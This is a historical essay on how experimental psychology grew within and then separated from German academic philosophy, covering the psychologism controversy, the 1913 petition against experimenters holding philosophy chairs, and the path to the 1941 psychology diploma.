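Wundt, the former physiologist, wrote long works of philosophy, while two men trained as philosophers gave up philosophy for experiments. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect from Ben-David and Collins. Their journals show the same contrast. Wundt called his *Philosophical Studies*. In 1890 Ebbinghaus helped to found the *Journal for Psychology and Physiology of the Sense Organs*, whose title page listed Helmholtz and four other current or former physiologists. That list is better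 evidence that Ebbinghaus wanted the backing of physiologists than the fact that he had read Fechner. Perhaps each man emphasized what he lacked. Wundt already had a reputation as a physiologist and needed philosophers to accept him, while Ebbinghaus needed to show that a philosopher could be a scientist. If so, both were concerned about their standing, but with different audiences.

Brentano never had a laboratory, though he said he had asked the Austrian government for one as early as the mid-1870s. Stumpf was unsure how much laboratory research he wanted. In 1893 the Prussian government offered him an institute in Berlin with twice the budget of Wundt's. He asked for a smaller teaching seminar instead and wrote that he could not follow the example of "Wundt and the Americans". A few years later he changed his mind, and between 1898 and 1913 he petitioned for more money six times. Ash counts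 eleven psychologists who came out of his institute in 27 years.

Külpe, who had studied with both Müller and Wundt, went further than his teachers in using experiments to study thinking. At Würzburg he and his students gave one another problems and described how they had solved them. They concluded that some thoughts involve no mental images. Wundt, who had taught Külpe how to run a laboratory, did not believe that psychologists could study thinking through such experiments.

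### Should psychology leave philosophy?

By the early twentieth century, psychologists had to decide whether they still belonged with philosophers. Ebbinghaus argued in 1907 that psychology should become independent. He thought it would otherwise remain subordinate to philosophy. He also thought it had already grown too large for anyone to advance it properly while teaching and studying other branches of philosophy.

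In 1912 Külpe agreed with Ebbinghaus that experimental psychology was a separate science, but he thought philosophers should keep a psychology of their own. They would examine the concepts experimenters used and ask what the experimental results meant for logic, the theory of knowledge and metaphysics.

Wundt changed his mind about whether psychology was part of philosophy. In 1883 he called experimental psychology a part of philosophy, and by 1896 he thought it was well on the way to becoming an independent science. In 1913 he described it as both a part of philosophy and a science in its own right. He still opposed separate institutions for the two, because he thought psychologists and philosophers equally needed each other's disciplines.

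Stumpf went further and denied that psychology was leaving philosophy. He saw psychology as the foundation of the philosophical disciplines and the link between them. He admitted that some experiments were too specialized to count as philosophy, but did not think this changed the character of the whole subject.

The kind of work each man did seems to explain these views better than self-interest does. Wundt and Stumpf used psychology to answer philosophical questions, so a separation would have split their own work. Ebbinghaus did little philosophy, so he had less to lose. Self-interest may also have influenced Wundt and Stumpf, since experimenters who left philosophy risked losing their claim to its chairs. But Ebbinghaus held a philosophy chair too, and he argued for leaving.

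### A growing share of the chairs

Meanwhile, experimental psychologists were getting more of the philosophy chairs in Germany. Kusch takes these figures from a count that Max Frischeisen-Köhler published in 1913:

| Year | Philosophy chairs | Held by experimental psychologists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 39 | 3 | 7.7% |
| 1900 | 42 | 6 | 14.3% |
| 1913 | 44 | 10 | 22.7% |

Ben-David and Collins used slightly different totals, including 48 chairs for 1910. Kusch's list of the ten psychologists in 1913 leaves out Wundt, who kept his chair until 1917, so there may have been eleven. These differences are small compared with the rise.

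Seven of the ten on Kusch's list were Wundt's students or students of his students. The Leipzig laboratory had therefore trained people, directly or through its former members, who could win chairs at other universities and teach the next generation there.

Ben-David and Collins would expect this growth if philosophy offered good openings to people with scientific methods. Ross and Ash thought instead that philosophy was highly competitive, and that young philosophers specialized in experimental psychology because expertise in a science gave them an advantage over their rivals. The count of chairs fits both explanations, but Ross and Ash's does not depend on philosophy having been easy to enter, and the figures on junior posts gave little reason to think it was.

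Between 1892 and 1913, the number of philosophy chairs rose by five, while the number held by experimental psychologists rose by seven. The number held by other philosophers fell from 36 to 34, and in 1913 many of them petitioned against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimenters.

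## Why did German philosophers want experimental psychologists out of philosophy chairs?

The philosophers who petitioned in 1913 had the practical complaint that experimenters were taking posts meant for philosophers. Many of them also believed that psychology could not provide the foundations of philosophy. German philosophers had been arguing about this since the 1880s, and those who thought it a mistake to base philosophy on psychology usually called the mistake "psychologism".

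### Is logic about how people think?

Psychologism is the view that all of logic, or the theory of knowledge, concerns facts about the mind. For example, according to the law of non-contradiction, a statement and its denial cannot both be true, so it cannot be raining and not raining in the same place at the same time. Psychologism interprets this law as the fact that nobody can believe both statements at once. Another interpretation is that the law is a fact about the statements themselves, and would hold even if everybody believed both.

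John Stuart Mill had called logic a branch of psychology, and several German logicians agreed. Theodor Lipps called logic "the physics of thought". Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch psychologist and philosopher, held that one could say for the time being only that all human beings probably reject contradictions.

Kusch, in *Psychologism, History of*, lists their reasons for this view and who seems to have held each one. Lipps and Heymans argued that logic is part of psychology because psychology studies all the laws of thought and logic studies only some of them. Wilhelm Wundt argued that logic tells people how they ought to think, and that rules for an activity have to rest on the science that describes it, which for thinking is psychology. Theodor Elsenhans pointed out that people recognize a logical truth because it strikes them as self-evident, which is a mental experience. Benno Erdmann argued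 that logic holds only for human beings, because we cannot conceive of a radically different logic and the limits of what we can conceive are limits of our minds.

### Husserl's arguments of 1900

Edmund Husserl attacked all of this in the *Prolegomena*, the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He was then a little-known Privatdozent who had himself published a psychological account of number in 1891. Three of his arguments have the same form: psychological laws have a certain feature that logical laws lack, so logical laws are not psychological laws.

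| | Psychological laws | Logical laws |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Inexact, like the laws of weather | Exact |
| How people know them | By generalizing from experience, so they are only probable | Without appeal to experience, and with certainty |
| What they imply | That certain mental facts exist | Nothing about what exists |

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Husserl's critics rejected nearly all of them. Kusch collects their replies, most of which later philosophers forgot.

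Moritz Schlick objected in 1910 to Husserl's premise that psychological laws are inexact. Someone who thinks that the laws of logic are psychological will say that at least these psychological laws are exact, so Husserl could not assume the opposite without assuming his conclusion. Schlick added that a law can be exact even if our knowledge of it is poor. Heymans made a similar point using gravitation, a part of physics that became exact long before the rest.

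This is a good reply to the argument as Husserl stated it. But Schlick and Heymans still needed an exact psychological law to replace the law of non-contradiction, and "nobody ever believes a contradiction" does not look like one, because people often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The second argument ended in a standoff. Wilhelm Jerusalem, one of the few philosophers who accepted the label "psychologism" for his own view, compared his reasoning with Husserl's. Both held that people learn the laws of nature from experience. Jerusalem believed that logical laws are laws of nature, so he concluded that people learn them from experience too. Husserl believed that people know logical laws without experience, so he concluded that they are not laws of nature. Jerusalem thought his position was stronger because he treated his premise as a working rule that he would give up if it proved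 unfruitful, whereas Husserl treated his as beyond question.

Jerusalem's position faces a difficulty, because a researcher who tests a general law against experience has to count some observations as contradicting it, and so relies on the law of non-contradiction before he has any evidence for it. Husserl admitted that this is not circular in the ordinary sense, since the researcher uses the law as a rule of reasoning and not as a premise. He also knew the objection that logicians use logical rules when they prove things about logic, and he answered that they can lay down the most basic laws as axioms and do not have to prove them.

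The third argument concerns rules such as "if p is true, and q is true whenever p is, then q is true". Husserl pointed out that this rule does not imply that any mind exists. Schlick replied that people only encounter logical statements in acts of judging, and that without everything mental, only the fact the judgment was about would remain. Schlick may be right about how people encounter logical statements, but it does not follow that the statements are about acts of judging. Astronomy, for example, is not about looking, even though people learn about the moon by looking at it.

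### Machines and mistakes

Husserl had a more direct answer to the claim that logic describes the laws of thought. A calculating machine gives results that agree with arithmetic, but the laws of physics, not arithmetic, explain how it works. Similarly, people may often think logically because of psychological causes that logic does not describe.

Husserl also answered the argument that logic belongs to psychology because it gives rules for thinking. "Whoever believes p, and believes that q is true whenever p is, should believe q" is an instruction to thinkers, but the law behind it does not mention thinkers. A truth from any science can be turned into an instruction, so yielding instructions does not make logic part of psychology. Husserl granted that some practical advice about reasoning does depend on psychology, because it has to allow for the limits of the human mind.

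If the laws of logic described how the mind works, he argued, nobody could break them, yet people reason badly all the time. Heymans denied that people who reason badly break the laws. He thought a person who draws a wrong conclusion has misunderstood or misremembered the premises, and then reasons correctly from the mistaken version. This is probably true of some mistakes, but it is hard to test as a claim about all of them, because one can nearly always find a misunderstanding that would make the inference valid.

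### Could another species have another logic?

Husserl's main charge was relativism. Erdmann had written that the laws of logic are necessary only for human thought as we have known it so far. Husserl took this to mean that the same judgment could be true for one species and false for another. He thought this absurd, because the meaning of "true" rules out a judgment being both true and false. In his view, creatures that accept contradictions are either wrong or mean something else by "true".

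He also found a fallacy in Erdmann's reasoning. If logic depended on the human mind, people would be unable to conceive of a different logic, and they are in fact unable to. But there may be another reason for this inability, so it does not follow that logic depends on the human mind.

The critics had a stronger argument against Husserl's belief that truths exist whether or not anybody thinks them. He held that the law of gravity was true before Newton discovered it. Christoph Sigwart agreed that the planets already moved as the law describes. But he answered that only a statement or opinion can be true, and nobody had stated the law before Newton.

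Husserl had argued that if truth depended on human beings, then without them there would be no truth, yet it would be true that there was none. Julius Schultz parodied this in 1903 by arguing that if there were no speakers there would be no sentences, yet the sentence "there are no sentences" would still exist. The parody shows that Husserl's argument works only for someone who already accepts that truths do not need thinkers, which Sigwart and Schultz denied.

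Jerusalem defended the relativist in another way. He argued that two species with completely different minds would have no judgments in common. One species could then never hold true what the other held false, so the contradiction Husserl complained of could not arise.

### Frege and the neo-Kantians

Kusch finds almost all of Husserl's main arguments in earlier work by Gottlob Frege, a mathematician and logician at Jena. Frege's central point, as he put it in 1893, was that being true differs from being taken to be true. Psychology can explain why people accept a statement, but a statement that everyone accepts may still be false. He thought the phrase "law of thought" had misled logicians because it can refer either to how people think or to how they should think. He also argued that numbers cannot be ideas in people's minds, since each person would then have a number two of their own.

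Frege was more cautious than Husserl about what such arguments could achieve. A logician can justify one logical law by deriving it from another, but cannot do this for the most basic laws, so Frege did not think he could refute a determined opponent. His arguments had little influence in Germany at the time. Mulligan (1995) summarizes Kusch's reasons in *Psychologism And Its History Revalued*, a review of Kusch's book: mathematical logic was unpopular, Jena was more isolated than Göttingen, where Husserl later taught, and Husserl mixed praise with his criticism while Frege only criticized.

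The neo-Kantians had their own case against psychologism and did not think they needed Husserl's. Wilhelm Windelband argued in 1884 that an empirical theory cannot justify the principles of logic, because every empirical theory already depends on them. He thought that if philosophers looked for principles that all cultures accept, they would find only the wish to be happy.

Windelband and his followers separated logic from psychology the same way they separated values from facts. Richard Kroner based logic on the principle that everyone who reasons ought to think what is true. Husserl considered this defence too weak, because a psychologist could say that thinking as one ought to is one kind of thinking. Kroner and his teacher Heinrich Rickert replied that Husserl's realm of timeless truths was a disguised form of psychologism.

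### A charge that anyone could bring

By then "psychologism" had no agreed meaning. Kusch examined about 200 German and Austrian works from 1866 to 1931 that used the word, and found 139 writers accused of psychologism. Of the 61 accusers, 22 were themselves accused. Nearly twenty authors brought the charge against Husserl, some because he relied on self-evidence and others because he wanted to found logic on a "descriptive psychology" of his own.

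Philosophers defined psychologism in incompatible ways. In 1892 Carl Stumpf had described it as the reduction of all philosophy to psychology. Rickert's definition covers anyone who holds that truths exist outside every mind, but Stumpf's does not. Windelband treated psychologism as a descendant of materialism. The Catholic philosopher Constantin Gutberlet welcomed "modern psychologism" in 1898, but by 1911 he was presenting it as a product of Protestantism.

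Philosophers still took the label seriously. Max Heinze, who had been appointed at Leipzig together with Wundt, edited a standard history of philosophy with a section headed "Psychologism". In 1899 the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong wrote to Heinze asking to be left out of that section.

### Cohen's chair at Marburg

The quarrel over posts reached a crisis at Marburg after Hermann Cohen, who led the neo-Kantians there with Paul Natorp, retired in June 1912. *O Manifesto dos filósofos alemães contra a psicologia experimental* (Araujo, 2013) reports that Cohen and Natorp wanted the chair to go to Ernst Cassirer, a philosopher of their own school, but the faculty chose Erich Jaensch, an experimental psychologist. Jaensch had studied with Hermann Ebbinghaus and taken his doctorate with Georg Elias Müller.

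On 12 October Natorp protested in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, one of Germany's best-known newspapers, in an article titled "The Academic Legacy of Hermann Cohen: Psychology or Philosophy?" He believed that the chair belonged to a school of philosophy and that the faculty had given it to someone who worked in a different subject.

Philosophers had a further reason to worry when a chair had a laboratory, because they could not easily win it back. As Araujo explains, a philosopher who taught psychology in the traditional way did not know how to run experiments or use the instruments, so he had little hope of a chair with an institute attached. An experimenter who won a chair and built up a laboratory therefore made it likely that his successor would be an experimenter too.

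### What the petition asked for

Early in 1913 the professors Natorp, Rickert, Windelband, Husserl, Alois Riehl and Rudolf Eucken drew up a declaration. Three of them worked alongside an experimental psychologist. Natorp now had Jaensch at Marburg, Husserl had Müller at Göttingen, and Riehl had Stumpf in Berlin. They sent the declaration to the philosophical faculties of Germany, Austria and Switzerland to collect signatures, and published it in March in the journal *Logos*. Four other journals also printed it.

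The signatories wrote that experimental psychology had made such gratifying progress that it was now an independent discipline and needed a researcher's full energy. Yet it had no chairs of its own, and philosophy chairs had repeatedly gone to men who spent most or all of their time on experiments. They thought this had been understandable when the science was young, but argued that it was now harming philosophy, just as more students were becoming interested in philosophy and wanted guidance on general questions about the world and how to live.

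The philosophers asked that universities in future support experimental psychology only by creating separate chairs for it. Where an experimental psychologist already held an old philosophy chair, they wanted the authorities to set up a new philosophy chair.

Nobody would have lost his post, but the second request was ambitious. One new chair for each of the ten experimenters would have raised the number of chairs held by other philosophers from 34 to 44. Max Frischeisen-Köhler, the Berlin lecturer who had counted the chairs, signed the petition.

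Mulligan reports 107 signatories, while Araujo lists 106. On Araujo's list, 59 are titled professor and 47 only doctor. Most of the 47 were probably Privatdozenten who hoped for a chair, and some of the 59 were extraordinary professors who also hoped for one. Cassirer, whom the Marburg faculty had passed over, was among the 47. So many of the signatories stood to gain personally if experimenters stopped competing for philosophy chairs.

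Jerusalem also signed the petition, although he openly defended psychologism, and so did Schlick, who had attacked Husserl's arguments in print three years earlier. Their signatures suggest that the petition was not a vote against psychologism. Its text is about specialization and teaching, and does not mention logic or psychologism. A person could consistently think that logic rests on psychology and that someone who spends his days in a laboratory should not hold a chair of philosophy.

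### The replies

Wundt replied in February, before the petition was printed, with *Die Psychologie im Kampf ums Dasein* ("Psychology's Struggle for Existence"). He opposed separation and criticized the psychologists who wanted it as well as the philosophers. He complained that both sides were arguing about whether psychology deserved to be independent, and nobody was asking how far a psychologist can do without philosophy. In his view, a psychologist who goes deeply enough into his own problems meets philosophical questions and has to think them through himself.

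Wundt's career supported his claim that psychologists need philosophy, but the claim did not answer the petitioners' complaint. Psychologists could need philosophy and still not be the best people to teach it, and few of the younger experimenters wrote on ethics and metaphysics as Wundt did.

Karl Marbe, a former student of Wundt's, was more suspicious. He argued that the campaign was really against modern psychology as a whole, and that the signatories were not competent to judge it. The petition's wording gives little support to the first charge, since the signatories praised experimental psychology and wanted chairs for it. But Marbe still had grounds for concern, because the signatories could not create those chairs. If the ministries had kept experimenters out of philosophy posts, as the signatories advised, and then found no money for new chairs in psychology, psychologists would have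 lost their only way to a full professorship.

The dispute spread beyond philosophy and psychology. Historians who explained the past through psychology had their own interest in psychology's standing. Karl Lamprecht, a Leipzig historian whose critics had accused his historical writing of psychologism, published "A Danger for the Human Sciences" in the Berlin magazine *Die Zukunft*. The sociologist and philosopher Georg Simmel, who had signed the petition, answered him there in an open letter, and Lamprecht replied.

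### Kusch's explanation

Kusch sees the argument about logic and the argument about chairs as parts of one conflict. Ben-David and Collins had written of role hybridization, and Kusch calls the philosophers' reaction to it "role purification". As experimenters gained chairs, some claimed that psychology was the heart of philosophy or the key to progress in it. The "pure philosophers", among them the neo-Kantians, Husserl, Eucken and Wilhelm Dilthey, responded by trying to define the philosopher's role to exclude experimental work. The charge of psychologism helped them because it presented a colleague's use of psychology as a philosophical mistake.

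The dates give this some support. In Kusch's sample, 53 of the 80 works containing accusations of psychologism appeared between 1902 and 1914, when experimenters were gaining chairs. Husserl, Natorp, Rickert and Windelband also took part in both disputes, writing against psychologism and helping to draw up the petition.

Competition for posts may explain why so many philosophers took up these arguments after 1900, but it does not explain why anyone first made them. Windelband and Frege published their first attacks in 1884, when experimental psychologists held very few chairs. Frege was a mathematician and was not competing for a chair of philosophy, and Husserl came to the subject through problems in his own theory of number.

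The choice of targets is also puzzling if philosophers used the charge mainly to drive out experimenters. Only about ten experimental psychologists held German philosophy chairs in 1913, so most of the 139 accused must have been something else. Phenomenology, Husserl's method of describing experience as it appears to the person who has it, attracted more accusations than any other school.

Kusch could answer that when schools competed over who was a real philosopher, each had to prove its own purity, and one way to do so was to find psychology in its rivals' work. This is plausible, but it makes the charge a tactic in a rivalry between philosophical schools that would have existed without any laboratories. Jerusalem's and Schlick's signatures also suggest this. The two disputes overlapped and probably made each other worse, but a philosopher could take opposite sides in them.

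### How the disputes ended

The accusations stopped almost completely when the First World War began. In his summary of the controversy, Kusch explains that public attacks on colleagues seemed improper in wartime and that the two groups now had different work. Pure philosophers wrote in praise of the German "genius of war", while experimental psychologists tested and trained soldiers.

A brief revival after 1918 ended by the late 1920s. According to Kusch, the educated public had become hostile to science and systematic knowledge, and few people still wanted a scientific philosophy built on experimental psychology. Many psychologists continued the applied work they had begun during the war. Others, who wanted to stay in philosophy departments, adopted the more philosophical psychology of Dilthey or Husserl. Phenomenologists did well in this climate because some of them took up themes from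 the popular "philosophy of life", which valued lived experience above scientific reasoning.

The war explains well why the dispute suddenly went quiet in 1914, but it did not settle the dispute, and ill feeling lasted. Araujo mentions that nearly ten years after the petition, the philosophical faculty at Jena opposed a ministry plan for a chair of experimental psychology. Eucken, one of the petition's six authors, had been Jena's professor of philosophy when he asked for such chairs. The faculty's opposition would not have surprised Marbe, though it may not tell us much about the views of its philosophers.

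Mulligan disputes much of what Kusch says about the 1920s. Wolfgang Köhler, Kurt Koffka and Karl Bühler were experimenters who also worked out scientific philosophies of mind, so that project had not died. He suggests that psychologists lost interest in defending psychologism for an intellectual reason. Older psychologists had tended to explain thought as separate ideas linked by association, but Gestalt psychologists such as Köhler and Koffka showed that perceptions have a richer structure, in which the whole is not just a collection of parts. Mulligan also doubts that phenomenology won. He thinks that only the word "phenomenology" prevailed in Germany, while the careful work of the *Logical Investigations* was soon pushed aside.

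Mulligan also objects more generally that Kusch writes about a German quarrel, although Franz Brentano and Husserl belonged to an Austrian tradition with a much stronger interest in logic. Brentano and his pupils distinguished between describing mental acts, which they regarded as a philosophical task, and finding the causes of those acts by experiment. Kusch knows the distinction but, in Mulligan's view, makes too little of it. It allowed Brentano to insist that logical connections differ from causal ones without sharing Husserl and Frege's belief in truths that exist outside every mind. If that is right, philosophers did not have to choose between psychologism and a realm of timeless truths, although many disputants argued as if they did.

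### Does it matter why an argument won?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not the person making it wants a chair. Natorp was disappointed over Marburg and Marbe wanted to protect his profession, but neither motive affects whether the law of non-contradiction is a fact about the human mind.

Kusch writes that he wants to "situate rather than reduce" philosophical arguments, and he sets out Frege's and Husserl's reasoning at length before he brings in any sociology. He wants to know why some arguments became important when they did and why philosophers ignored others. Following the sociologist David Bloor, he points out that a technical debate about logic can also be a debate about who should get a professorship, without the technical part being a pretext.

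Kusch also adopts Bloor's stricter rule that a sociologist should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way, and should never say that people accepted a view because it was true or reasonable. Mulligan objects that the truth of a belief is often a good part of the explanation. If people at a window believe that it is raining, the simplest explanation is usually that it is raining. He thinks the rule also prevents Kusch from asking why good philosophy sometimes gives way to bad, which is what Mulligan thinks happened here.

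Mulligan is right about the rain, but psychologism is a harder case because opinion changed between 1900 and 1920 though the arguments hardly did. If Husserl's conclusion was true, it was also true in 1905, when many able philosophers rejected it, so its truth alone cannot explain why resistance later faded. Something else must have changed, so Kusch's account of careers and the war is at least the right kind of explanation.

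The quality of the arguments against psychologism may still have mattered. Mulligan notes that they won approval from well-qualified judges, such as the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Polish logicians also rejected psychologism, some without accepting timeless truths, and competition for German philosophy chairs can hardly explain why they did.

The social history does affect how far one should trust the later consensus. Many twentieth-century philosophers took it as settled that Frege and Husserl had refuted psychologism. Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have heard the objections and answered them, but in Germany the objections of Schlick, Sigwart, Heymans and others seem to have been forgotten more than answered. Anyone who wants to know whether psychologism is false therefore has to go back to the arguments.

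Some philosophers have done so and found them weaker than their reputation. Kusch cites Susan Haack, who in 1978 defended a modest version of psychologism, in which logic prescribes how people should reason. Brian Ellis went further and revived Lipps's comparison with physics. Physicists state laws for idealized objects, such as bodies that move without friction, and real objects follow them only roughly. Ellis proposed that the laws of logic describe an ideally rational set of beliefs in the same way, so ordinary mistakes do not refute them. This answers Husserl's point about bad reasoning better than Heymans did, provided that Ellis can say what makes a set of beliefs ideally rational without relying on logic.

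## When did psychology become a separate discipline in Germany?

The philosophers who signed the 1913 petition wanted universities to create separate chairs for experimental psychology. In 1936, 57 years after Wundt opened his laboratory, Germany had one chair of psychology, according to *Die Entwicklung des Psychologiestudiums in Deutschland* (Weber, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2024). A handbook for foreign students explained that year that most universities offered psychology as a main subject only together with philosophy.

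Mitchell Ash bases his main objection to the usual founding story on this delay. Ben-David and Collins had claimed that role hybridization marked psychology's "take-off into sustained growth" as a discipline. Ash answered that Wundt's laboratory did not lead to an independent discipline in the German universities, where experimenters remained professors of philosophy. In *Academic Politics in the History of Science* he also questioned Ben-David's later claim that the psychologists wanted to revolutionize philosophy and win academic recognition for their approach. Ash found no evidence that they wanted a revolution, and noted that Ben-David never said whether they won the recognition.

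### Professors of philosophy in 1933

A professor's title mattered because it named the subject he had to teach. Rommel (1990), in *Developments in German Psychology Under the Rule of the Swastika*, lists fifteen prominent psychologists who held professorships in January 1933. Ten of the posts were in philosophy, alone or combined with other subjects. Wolfgang Köhler, director of the psychological institute in Berlin, and Felix Krueger, Wundt's successor at Leipzig, were both professors of philosophy. Two more psychologists were professors of pedagogy, the theory of education. Only three had posts in psychology that did not include philosophy: William Stern at Hamburg, Wilhelm Peters at Jena, and David Katz at Rostock, whose post also covered pedagogy.

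Many of these men both ran laboratories and taught philosophy, and their institutes often depended on philosophy or pedagogy seminars for support. Abib (1998), in *Virada Social na Historiografia da Psicologia e Independência Institucional da Psicologia*, cites Ash's observation that leading psychologists of the 1920s still saw no need to free themselves from philosophy.

### Psychology for schoolteachers

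Horst Gundlach's explanation of why psychology remained part of philosophy for so long centers on state examinations more than laboratories. In *The two kinds of applied psychology*, Gundlach (2007) writes that in August 1824 the Prussian ministry required future teachers at the state's academic secondary schools to study psychology at university and pass an examination in it. (Weber and colleagues, including Gundlach, give the date as 1825.) In January 1826 the ministry added psychology to the examination for physicians. At that time no university in the world had a chair of psychology or a psychological laboratory.

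Philosophers taught and examined the subject. Future teachers could meet the requirement just by attending one main lecture course and reading the lecture notes. The physicians' examination disappeared around 1860, but most other German states adopted the one for teachers, and it still exists. Gundlach (2012), in *Germany*, calls the result a "miniature discipline" in the philosophical faculty. He argues that experimental psychology developed separately, within physiology, and that Wundt brought the two together in his laboratory. Teo (2007), in *Local institutionalization, discontinuity, and German textbooks of psychology, 1816-1854*, also finds that psychology became locally established at German universities in the first half of the nineteenth century.

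Gundlach's account fills a gap in Ben-David and Collins's 1966 theory. Their three conditions explain why a physiologist would want a philosophy chair, but not why a philosophical faculty would want him. If Gundlach is right, the faculty needed somebody to lecture on psychology to each new group of future teachers, and a man who had written a large book on the subject was a sensible choice. The rule also gave psychologists a reason to stay in philosophy. Their students had to attend because psychology was part of the philosophy examination, so a psychologist who left might have lost much of his audience.

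But the rule was nearly fifty years old when Wundt got his first chair, so it cannot explain why experimental psychology began when it did. The rule also did not require experiments, so a follower of Herbart could teach the course. Wundt's German posts were in Baden and Saxony, not Prussia, so the argument depends on what those states required of their teachers. Records showing how many students at Wundt's lectures were future teachers would help settle how much the rule mattered to him.

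The 1933 titles give Gundlach some further support. Six of the fifteen posts included pedagogy, so training teachers was still part of many psychologists' work more than a century after the Prussian order.

### New employers after 1914

Before the First World War, almost nobody thought of psychology as an occupation outside the universities. Teachers, doctors and judges were supposed to learn some psychology and apply it themselves. In 1913, in a magazine for the general public, Aloys Fischer, a Privatdozent in Munich, proposed a new profession, the "psychological practitioner". Gundlach knows of no discussion that followed.

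Ash's 2002 lecture, *Psychologie als Wissenschaft und Beruf seit 1850*, describes how psychologists adapted laboratory methods for the German army during the war. They helped develop equipment for locating artillery and tested how well air observers could distinguish things by sight. They also measured reaction times, as Wundt's students had done to study attention, to help the army choose drivers.

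After the war, industry, public offices and even trade unions asked for trained psychologists. At their 1921 congress in Marburg, practitioners founded a union to keep untrained people out of the work and to prepare a recognized course of study. Its president was Karl Marbe, who had attacked the philosophers' petition eight years earlier.

Rommel, using figures from Ash and the historian Ulfried Geuter, reports six new professorships at universities and technical colleges between 1918 and 1927. By 1932 students could take applied psychology at nine technical colleges and a business college, as well as at universities. Technical colleges trained engineers, who could use tests of workers and machines, and had fewer philosophers who might object to such posts.

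New universities also had fewer established claims to defend. *100 Jahre akademische Psychologie in Hamburg* dates academic psychology there to 1911, eight years before the city had a university. In 1916, Stern took over the Hamburg laboratory from Ernst Meumann, Wundt's former assistant. Jena was an old university whose philosophical faculty had opposed a chair of experimental psychology, but it got a psychological institute under Peters in 1923.

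In 1930, a student still had little chance of earning a living from psychology. Abib, citing Geuter's figures, reports that an official survey that year found about thirty psychologists in public institutions in all of Germany. Half worked in vocational guidance and twelve in the army. A careers handbook from the same year described the prospects of a university teacher in psychology as extremely poor.

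One reason is that people in other occupations continued to do psychological work. Physicians and engineers applied psychology's methods in health services and industry. Schlicht's *The world of deviance in the classroom* describes how elementary schools in the 1920s used "observation sheets" to record pupils' mental and moral characteristics. A school could give these sheets to a teacher, so growing interest in psychology did not automatically create jobs for psychologists.

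Practitioners needed a qualification that would set them apart. In 1932 the academic society and the practitioners' union set up a committee to design an examination, but the Nazis came to power the following year and the plans collapsed.

### The dismissals

In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Five of Rommel's fifteen professors lost their chairs because they were Jewish: Stern, Peters, Katz, Adhémar Gelb at Halle and Max Wertheimer at Frankfurt. Wertheimer had already resigned in March, after hearing Hitler speak on the radio.

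The Nazis drove out Stern, Peters and Katz, the three men whose posts were in psychology without philosophy. Rostock then lost its chair, and Hamburg gave Stern's to art history. Jena filled its post at once, so it may have been the one chair of psychology that Weber and colleagues count in 1936. If so, Germany had so few separate chairs in 1936 partly because of these expulsions. Ash is right that psychology became independent late, but it was more independent by 1933 than the 1936 figure suggests.

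The psychologists' society lost about 15 per cent of its 339 members and four of the seven people on its executive committee, and the remaining members made no attempt to help them. Köhler was the only psychologist who openly resisted the dismissals. He gave up his Berlin chair in 1935 and went to the United States. Otto Selz, who held a chair of psychology at the business college in Mannheim, lost his post in 1933 and was murdered at Auschwitz in 1943.

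### The diploma of 1941

Psychology gained more posts under the Nazis than it lost, and Geuter wrote the main history of how this happened. In the chapter *On the way to becoming an independent discipline* in the English edition (1992), he treats the Nazi years as part of the period when psychology established itself at the universities.

The army was growing quickly in the 1930s and wanted psychologists to help choose its officers. The psychologists mostly watched candidates in simulated command situations and judged whether each had a strong will and could win the loyalty of his men. Ash notes that these qualities closely resembled the traditional ideal of the Prussian officer. Written tests mattered less, and methods based on "racial psychology" did not work in practice.

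But the army could not easily tell who was a competent psychologist. The only qualification was a doctorate, and many universities did not recognize psychology as a separate doctoral subject (Geuter, *University courses in psychology and the development of the Diploma Examination Regulations*, 1992). The army therefore relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting people who had taken their doctorate with Narziß Ach at Göttingen.

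The army, the practitioners and the leaders of the academic society therefore wanted a professional examination, and the ministry of education introduced one on 1 April 1941. Students took a preliminary examination in the basic subjects, including general and developmental psychology, the study of character, and philosophy. The main examination covered applied subjects such as psychological testing and education. Students also had to complete a course of laboratory experiments and three placements outside the university. Those who passed could call themselves *Diplom-Psychologe* ("graduate psychologist") without taking a doctorate.

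For the universities, the most important part of the Diploma Examination Regulations was an order that each have at least one chair of psychology, separate from philosophy, and an institute with assistants, a laboratory and a library. Until then, supporters of a new chair had to argue for it at each university, sometimes against fierce opposition. Under the order, a university without a chair could not train psychologists. Philosophers did not object, but physicians did, and they had the word "medical" removed from the list of examination subjects. Geuter reports in *The Diploma Examination Regulations and their consequences* (1992) that the chairman of the psychologists' society wrote to its members in unusually high spirits at Christmas 1941.

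Rommel regards the diploma as progress despite the losses. It was progress for the profession, but not clearly for the quality of the science. A third of the professors on her list had gone, and Weber and colleagues write that training certainly did not improve after 1933. Abib concludes that German psychology won recognition more as a useful profession than as a science. The army's part in the diploma supports his conclusion, although the army could use psychologists only because university institutes had already trained some. The army trusted Ach's students, and Ach had done experiments on the will and worked with Külpe's group at Würzburg, so the Leipzig tradition had some part in the result.

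The government abolished the army's psychological service in 1942. Gundlach thinks this was lucky for psychologists, because after the war they could tell the Allies that the Nazis had detested them. The diploma that the army had asked for continued after the army was gone, though some philosophers at the reopened universities opposed keeping psychology as an independent subject. By then universities had created chairs and filled several, including those at Münster and Berlin in 1942. In 1948 Bavaria approved new rules that closely resembled the wartime ones, without the Nazi vocabulary. Philosophy stayed on the list of basic subjects until the West German framework of 1973.

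### What counts as founding a discipline?

The date of psychology's founding in Germany depends on what one means by founding:

| Event | Date | Place or people |
|---|---|---|
| First continuously operating laboratory | 1879 | Wundt at Leipzig |
| First group that reproduced itself | 1890s | Wundt's pupils, such as Külpe, began to train experimenters of their own |
| First separate university chair | Probably 1920s | Jena or Hamburg |
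| First professional degree | 1941 | All universities, by order of the ministry |

None of these events began psychology as a field of knowledge. In the interview *Entrevista com Horst Gundlach* (Lauro and Marcellos, 2012), Gundlach complained that conferences on the centenary of Helmholtz's death discussed his physics and physiology but left out psychology, on the ground that he was not a psychologist. Helmholtz made important discoveries about the mind when psychology hardly existed as a discipline.

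Ben-David and Collins wanted to explain the group that reproduced itself, and their theory works best there, since all the followers they list for Wundt qualified after he got his chair at Leipzig. The theory explains less about the laboratory. It may help explain why Wundt was a professor of philosophy when he opened it, but he had begun his experiments while still in a medical faculty.

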